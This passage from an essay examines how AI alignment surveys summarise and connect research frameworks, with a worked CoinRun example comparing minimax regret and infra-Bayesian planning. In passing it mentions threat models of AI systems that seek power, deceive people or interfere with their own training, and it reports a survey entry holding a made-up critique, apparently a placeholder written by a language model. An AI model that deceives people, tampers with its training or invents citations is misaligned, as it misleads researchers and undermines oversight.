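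Copying the list from entry to entry has also made it less accurate. The forum's steering entry refers readers to work on steering a model's persona. Marks and colleagues treat the persona as a character that the network simulates, so at least some people who steer models assume that there is a simulated agent and try to change it. The forum copy also lists critiques of the whole family of methods, including Hubinger's 2025 essay on why alignment remains hard. The website's steering page repeats the assumption that there are no mesa-optimizers but omits Hubinger's essay, although he is the person best known for worrying about them.

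Shah's newsletter connected the frameworks more carefully when it covered inner alignment, because its summary separated the definition based on search from the one based on generalization. The CoinRun agent counts as an inner alignment failure under the second definition but may not under the first. Explaining this takes a paragraph, and a survey of 70 agendas usually doesn't have room for a paragraph on a single term.

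The Shallow Review does rate many agendas on a common scale, borrowed from the researcher Richard Ngo, that shows how hard alignment would have to be for an agenda to be worth doing. In the optimistic case, there are no stable mesa-optimizers and a model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning. In the worst case, networks seek power, deceive people without practice and interfere with their own training. With this scale, supporters of every framework have to answer a version of Hubinger's question. But the reviewers marked steering as suited to the "average case", while their key defines only optimistic, pessimistic and worst cases.

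### A connection left to the reader

The Shallow Review also leaves out a comparison that two of its entries would support. Its entry on the safety of reinforcement learning covers goal misgeneralization, the failure that Langosco and colleagues found in CoinRun, and lists a paper by Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues on minimax regret as a possible remedy. This method trains an agent for the level where it falls furthest short of the best possible score, instead of for the average level. Kosoy's agents also plan for the worst case. Her entry names goal misgeneralization among the problems her agenda might help to solve, but neither entry mentions the other.

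Suppose an agent in a game like CoinRun can either run right or spend some time looking for the coin. With invented numbers, its rewards are:

| Level | Runs right | Looks for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end | 10 | 9 |
| Coin somewhere else | 0 | 9 |
| No coin within reach | 0 | 0 |

If 98% of training levels are of the first kind and 1% are of each of the other two, an agent that runs right earns 9.8 points on average and one that looks for the coin earns 8.91, so ordinary training favors running right. Under minimax regret, the agent looks for the coin, because looking loses at most 1 point, in the first kind of level, while running right can lose 9, in the second.

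An infra-Bayesian agent that considered only the first two kinds of level would also look for the coin, because doing so would raise its worst case from 0 to 9. If it also considers the third kind, its worst case is 0 whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer either policy. The third kind makes no difference under minimax regret, because no policy could have done better there.

Kosoy also uses the word "regret" in her theorems, but she measures it against the reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. If that hypothesis allowed all three kinds of level, the guarantee would be 0, and neither policy would have any regret in her sense. Researchers on the two agendas could therefore misunderstand each other's results. A translator could prevent this with a short explanation, but would first have to notice that two entries in different branches of the tree were about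 the same problem.

### Blank spaces for judgment

In 2023 Gavin's template had a line for rating each agenda on criteria proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, including trustworthy leadership, the ability to keep secrets and commitment to the common good. He left the ratings as question marks, explaining that he wanted to remind readers how little they often know about one another and wasn't trying to embarrass anyone.

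Gavin was more willing to judge in his introduction. He wrote that the big AI companies seemed to be "betting the farm" on scalable oversight, in which people use AI to help them supervise more capable AI. He pointed out that this bet depends on there being no huge jumps in what models can do and no irreversible cases of a model learning the wrong lesson. Because he named these conditions, a supporter of scalable oversight could answer him. By 2025 his commentary had grown to 6,000 words, and he published it separately from the survey. The survey includes average safety scores for five AI companies, from 17% to 51%, but no scores for theories.

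The 2025 template has a space for critiques by other people. To fill it, the reviewers searched LessWrong's records of which posts link to which, papers citing each work on Google Scholar, and links they had collected during the year. They report that technical critiques are "somewhat rare" and that their own coverage is probably still severely lacking. They generally left out arguments on social networks.

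Few people have looked for critiques across the whole field, so this is some of the best evidence that the shortage of criticism isn't limited to the five frameworks. It is still weak, because a search that misses most critiques will make them seem rare. Gavin's entry on Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AI had a question mark under critiques in 2023, and the 2025 entry lists one. Either somebody wrote it in the meantime or the reviewers had missed it.

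The survey also has a "graveyard" for inactive agendas. For most agendas with no public work that year, the reviewers asked the people involved whether the survey had missed anything, which is more reliable than assuming the project had ended. But the graveyard lists names with almost no reasons, so a newcomer can learn from it that an agenda has stopped but not whether the idea failed.

### The critique that didn't exist

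After the 2025 edition appeared, a reader reported a serious error in its entry on AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment. The entry gave nonexistent titles for three of the company's works, including "Learning Representations of Alignment", although the links led to real work. It also listed a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", whose title and link were both made up. The link contained "example-critique", which suggested to the reader that a language model had written it as a placeholder. The reader supplied the correct titles and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

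The reviewers corrected the entry, which now lists three real papers and no critique. When another reader asked how much AI assistance they had used, they said they had written the review entirely themselves and pointed to their account of how they had used language models. According to that account, they gave the models one simple task at a time, such as extracting details from a page, and closely checked the results. An extraction mistake could explain a wrong title on a working link, but it less obviously explains a critique of work that nobody had criticized.

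One known error in about 70 entries doesn't make the survey unreliable, but readers are more likely to catch some errors than others. AE Studio's staff would probably notice if the survey got the name of one of their own papers wrong. But an invented critique of a theory whose founder had stopped working on it could stay up for years, and anyone counting critiques to measure how much the frameworks had engaged with one another would include it.

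### Whether anyone changed course

No founder is known to have changed a framework because of a survey or a newsletter. Wentworth made his revisions after long reviews by people who had read most of his work. None of the posts that link to the 2025 survey has a title that suggests a comparison of the five frameworks. They include study journals, a piece on forecasting methods and a post about which research would be good for all sentient beings. One reader commented that the survey helped them understand the layout of the field a little better every year, which is one of its purposes.

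The survey did prompt one reader, who knew one of the listed ideas well, to propose a connection to another. The entry on Byrnes describes a plan to base an AI's rewards on those in the human brain. The reader argued that a post on homeostasis, which the survey listed under a different heading, had much the same motivation. Most biological needs have an optimal range, so too much food or warmth is as bad as too little, whereas AI training usually treats more reward as always better.

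The survey ends with a passage by Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI. Over a decade in AI safety he had seen "an overall trend of divergence", in which research partners began with a common project and drifted apart over matters of taste. This seemed to change one spring, when he gave roughly the same talk he had been giving for a year and then had a discussion with Scott Garrabrant that affected his research in a way their earlier conversations hadn't. In the following weeks, he felt that he and his usual colleagues had arrived at a shared space. Demski doesn't credit a survey with this convergence, and the people involved had already been talking to one another for years.

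Surveyors who wanted to do more could commission critical readings, help organize conferences on the foundations of the field, and ask authors to state their own assumptions. Asking would take little effort, and a list that authors had endorsed would be better than one that a surveyor had inferred. Even an outsider can break a framework into claims that critics can test, as LawrenceC and Leon Lang showed with shard theory. Some organizations would have little to list, however. According to the survey, OpenAI has no public alignment agenda, only the personal views of one of its researchers.

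Critical readings would cost more. If each of the ten pairs of frameworks took a month, the readings would require ten months of skilled work. That would be a small expense for a grantmaker, but far more than the $50 to $200 prizes LessWrong has given for reviews. Conferences would give people more chances to have the kind of conversation Demski describes, but outsiders would learn nothing from it unless somebody wrote it down.

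The surveyors already ask experts to check the entries on their own subjects, which catches errors of fact, but each expert reviews only one framework. They could also ask Kosoy to check the entry on natural abstractions and Wentworth to check the entry on Kosoy's work, and print a few sentences from each on where the other's theory conflicts with their own.
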